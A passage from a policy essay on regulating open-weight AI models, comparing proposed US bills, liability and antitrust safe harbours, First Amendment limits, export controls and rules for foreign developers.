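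Anthropic has an obvious interest here, since the government took two of its models offline in June on a doubtful legal basis. Requiring officials to convince a judge would protect any developer from that kind of treatment. But the procedure is much too slow for open weights. If an evaluator finished on a Monday, the developer could publish the weights on Tuesday, before the evaluator reported a serious danger on Thursday and the department spent two weeks preparing its case. The law would need to forbid publication from the start of an assessment until the court had ruled, perhaps with a limit of 30 days so that officials couldn't delay a release indefinitely.

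### Why an imminent danger is the wrong test for weights

Anthropic's draft, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act reserve their emergency powers for immediate or imminent dangers. This makes sense for a closed model, because officials can leave it on the market while the danger is remote and order the developer to withdraw it if the danger becomes imminent.

The danger from an open-weight model may become imminent only after publication. Suppose a model can't carry out a serious cyberattack by itself, but a skilled team could train it to do so in three months. On release day nobody has started the training, so an official would struggle to call the danger imminent. Three months later the danger plainly is imminent, but an order to the developer would not affect the team's copy.

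A law could instead judge the decision to publish by whether a capable attacker could modify the model enough to cause a catastrophe, and how much more easily than with models already available. The developer's worst-case testing would supply most of the evidence. Officials would block more models under this standard than under an imminence test, including some that nobody would have misused. Lawmakers could limit such mistakes by applying the standard only to models that score above a published level in a dangerous field.

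### Who pays for harm done with a modified copy

Suppose a criminal downloads an open model, removes its refusals and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital can't find the criminal, so it sues the developer. In an ordinary American negligence case, the hospital would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage. The developer would reply that a stranger changed the model and committed the crime. The hospital would answer that people routinely remove refusals from open models, so the developer should have expected it.

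Special liability rules could make such cases easier or harder to win. The invented figures below show why neither choice works well alone. A developer earns $5 million a year from services related to its free model.

| | Useful model | Dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit to everyone else | $100 million | $100 million |
| Chance of a catastrophe each year | 1% | 5% |
| Damage if it happens | $2 billion | $4 billion |
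| Expected damage a year | $20 million | $200 million |
| Expected cost to a very large developer that has to pay for all of it | $20 million | $200 million |
| Expected cost to a developer worth $50 million | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |

The public would be better off with the useful model and without the dangerous one. A very large developer that had to pay for all the damage would publish neither, because even the useful model would cost the developer four times what the model earned. A developer worth $50 million would publish both, because it can't lose more than it owns, and most of the damage would fall on the victims regardless of the law. If developers paid for none of the damage, each would publish both models.

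Developers of closed models face a milder version of this problem because they can include part of the expected cost in what they charge users, while someone who gives away weights can't. This is a fair argument for treating publishers of weights more leniently, but only if something else stops them from releasing dangerous models.

A liability safe harbour could protect a publisher from lawsuits over other people's modifications if the model stayed below a set limit in a worst-case test, an independent body checked the work, and the publisher provided a public address for reporting flaws. A publisher that hid a bad result would lose the protection. In the example, the large developer could then publish the useful model without fear of a $2 billion judgment, while the dangerous one would probably fail the test.

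The drawback is that the hospital gets nothing if the test misses something. Lawmakers could require publishers to carry insurance or pay into a compensation fund, though insurers have little experience on which to base their prices. The required test would also need regular updates, or developers would keep passing one that no longer resembled what attackers do.

### The Manhattan Institute's safe harbour

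In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published by the Manhattan Institute in October 2026, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose a different kind of safe harbour, which would shield AI companies from antitrust law. Antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors, and the leading developers have asked Congress for this protection so that they can work together against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models by Chinese companies.

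In return, a company that used the protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation. The authors argue that many developers choose Chinese models partly because American companies release open weights too irregularly to plan around. They also point to tests in which Chinese models were far easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than American ones. Price matters too, because anyone with servers can offer a published model, and competition between hosts brings the price close to the cost of computing.

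The danger and appeal of an open model depend a good deal on how long after its commercial launch the weights are published. Open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on AISI's hacking tests. If a company published each model's weights a year after launch, Chinese developers would probably have released something stronger by then. Publication would add little danger, but the model would also have little appeal except to users who want an American model for legal or political reasons. If the company waited only three months, the model would compete well but would also give attackers new abilities sooner than they would otherwise get them.

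The proposal has other weak points:

- It protects companies from antitrust claims only. If a criminal used the published weights, the developer would face the same lawsuits as before.
- It is worth most to large companies that want to cooperate with each other. It offers little to a university or a start-up that already publishes weights.
- A company can decline. The leading developers hold back even their older models partly because they fear distillation, and full weights are more useful to a copier than answers from an API.
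- A promised schedule puts pressure on the evaluator. If a model fails a week before its date, the company will want a quick second opinion, and users who planned around the release will want it too.
- Companies that may lawfully share information about threats may also be tempted to coordinate on prices or release dates.

Congress could reduce the last two problems by having a government body choose the evaluator and by listing exactly what the companies may discuss. The proposal still has one advantage over the bills, because it tries to increase the supply of tested open models, while the bills mostly determine which releases to stop.

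### The July letter

In July 2026, Nvidia organised an open letter opposing limits on open-weight models, which the Trump administration was considering. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that much of the AI industry supported the letter. OpenAI and Google joined within days, after their initial absence became news. Anthropic did not join. It said it opposed a ban, but Masnick accuses it of supporting restrictions that would have much the same effect.

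All of these companies have something to gain from their positions. Nvidia sells chips, which every business that runs its own copy of a model has to buy or rent. OpenAI and Google earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, but both also publish open ones. Limits on Chinese rivals might have increased their sales, so signing went somewhat against their interests, although they signed only after criticism. Anthropic has published no open-weight models and would lose less than the others from strict rules. It would probably also gain customers if cheap open models disappeared.

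The letter shows that some of the world's richest companies would organise against a general ban. It is weaker evidence that they would oppose narrower duties, because a company can oppose a ban and still accept a worst-case test for its strongest models, as OpenAI did voluntarily with gpt-oss.

### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and courts are especially suspicious of laws that require a licence to publish. It is unclear whether weights count as speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections either way.

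The closest precedents concern computer code. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled against a licence requirement for publishing encryption source code, though the court later withdrew the ruling and never reheard the case. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. In 2001 a third upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but allowed the government to act against what the program did.

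Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is. Programmers write code partly for other programmers to read, whereas nobody can read Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion numbers as an argument. But researchers share ideas partly by publishing weights so that others can check their findings. Courts might well follow the DVD case and allow a restriction aimed at dangerous capabilities if it goes no further than necessary. A pause for models that do very well on a hacking test would then be easier to defend than a licence for every model above a certain size.

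Procedure would matter as well. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required officials to decide quickly, to go to court themselves if they wanted to stop a film, and to prove their case there. Anthropic's draft comes closer to this than a law that lets an agency refuse permission on its own authority. Critics of the draft are right that it would make it hard to block a model, but a court might require some of that difficulty for open weights. The 1965 ruling allows a short restraint while the court decides, so the 30-day wait suggested above might survive a challenge.

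The Constitution may protect an open release more than a closed one, which could make open releases, the riskier kind, harder to regulate. A developer that keeps its weights private and sells the model's answers has not published the weights, so a duty to test that service looks like ordinary business regulation.

### What export controls can reach

Export controls let the government require a licence before someone sends sensitive technology abroad. The Commerce Department used them against Anthropic's models in June. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open models only if applied at the right chokepoints.

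Weights are easier to control before publication, when they are on a few computers and the government knows whom to order, than afterwards, when they are on thousands of machines in many countries. US export rules also exclude most technology and software that is already public, and the rescinded Biden-era rule on model weights would have exempted published weights too. Using export controls to stop a first publication would raise the same First Amendment questions as the encryption cases.

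The government settled much of the encryption dispute in 2000 by letting people post source code without a licence as long as they notified officials. A similar rule for weights could require developers to give notice 30 days before publishing a model above a set capability. Officials would have time to test the model and warn defenders, and in rare cases could go to court to stop publication. This rule would burden developers much less than the MONITOR Act, and the government could run it with a small staff.

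Controls on chips work even after a model's weights are published, because a large model needs a lot of hardware. They can make it more expensive for a hostile government to run the model for millions of users or to train a better one from it. They are much less useful against a criminal who needs one copy for a few weeks and can rent computers from an ordinary cloud company.

### Binding foreign developers

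Most leading open-weight models come from China, where an American approval requirement would have little force. Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, for example, a developer could be fined up to $365 million for a single violation that lasted a year. An American company would have to pay, but a Beijing company with no property in the United States could refuse, and its weights would remain available.

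A strict duty that in practice applied only to American developers could make matters worse. If it delayed their open models by three months while Chinese companies released theirs on time, more American businesses would build on models that no American official had checked before release. This is the best argument for making the duties cheap and quick to meet, but it doesn't justify having none, and a weaker American rule would not make Chinese models safer.

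Congress has power over the American companies that distribute and use foreign models, such as Fireworks AI and Cursor. A law could forbid these companies from offering a new foreign model above a set capability level until someone has tested it, much as importers must make sure that foreign toys meet safety rules. CAISI could test each model once and publish the result, because hosts should not each have to pay for their own test.

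Moonshot would then have a reason to provide early access, because testing before release would get its model to American customers sooner. The rule would not affect people who download weights from a foreign website, including most criminals. It would mainly help businesses, which could learn about a model's weaknesses before building on it.

Some officials considered going further, and Masnick compares talk of banning Chinese models with the campaign against TikTok. The Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok in January 2025, mainly because the app could send data to its Chinese owner. That reasoning applies to Moonshot's own hosted service, but it applies poorly to a copy of Kimi K3 on an American company's server, which need not send Moonshot anything.

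The Commerce Department also has separate powers over foreign technology, which it used in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. That ban was effective partly because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, whereas downloaded weights keep working without them.

### The designs compared

The table sets out what each proposal would mean for someone about to publish weights.

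| Proposal and status | Trigger | Duty before release | Penalty or liability afterwards | Modified versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California; vetoed in 2024) | More than 10^26 training operations | Protect against unsafe modification; be able to shut the model down | Possible liability, which the developer could not shift to users by contract | Developer must guard against unsafe ones, but need only be able to shut down those it controls |
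| MONITOR Act (introduced in the Senate) | Advanced models | Get the government's approval | The government can block a dangerous model | Unclear whether each needs its own approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft of 2 December 2026) | Frontier models | Adopt a safety framework and let outsiders check it | Civil penalties; emergency power to stop a model | Sponsors' announcement does not mention them |
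| FRONTIER Act (introduced in July 2026, since revised) | Frontier developers, in tiers | Undergo regular audits, which need not come before a release | Up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency orders | Unclear who would answer for them |
| Senate duty of care (under negotiation in September 2026) | AI developers; details unsettled | Take reasonable steps and be able to prove it | The government could block an unsafe model | Depends on whether a reasonable developer would have expected them |
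| AI Kill Switch Act (introduced in July 2026) | The most advanced systems | Keep the ability to suspend the model or shut it down | Emergency orders from the Homeland Security Department | Developer cannot shut down copies it does not run |
| Anthropic's draft (not introduced; revision promised) | Frontier developers; blocking only for an imminent catastrophe | Undergo periodic outside evaluation | A court can block the model at the Commerce Department's request | An order to the developer would leave existing copies in use |
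| Manhattan Institute's safe harbour (think-tank proposal) | A company chooses antitrust protection | Pass an independent risk evaluation, then publish on schedule | Existing law; no protection from claims over misuse | Antitrust protection does not cover harm they cause |
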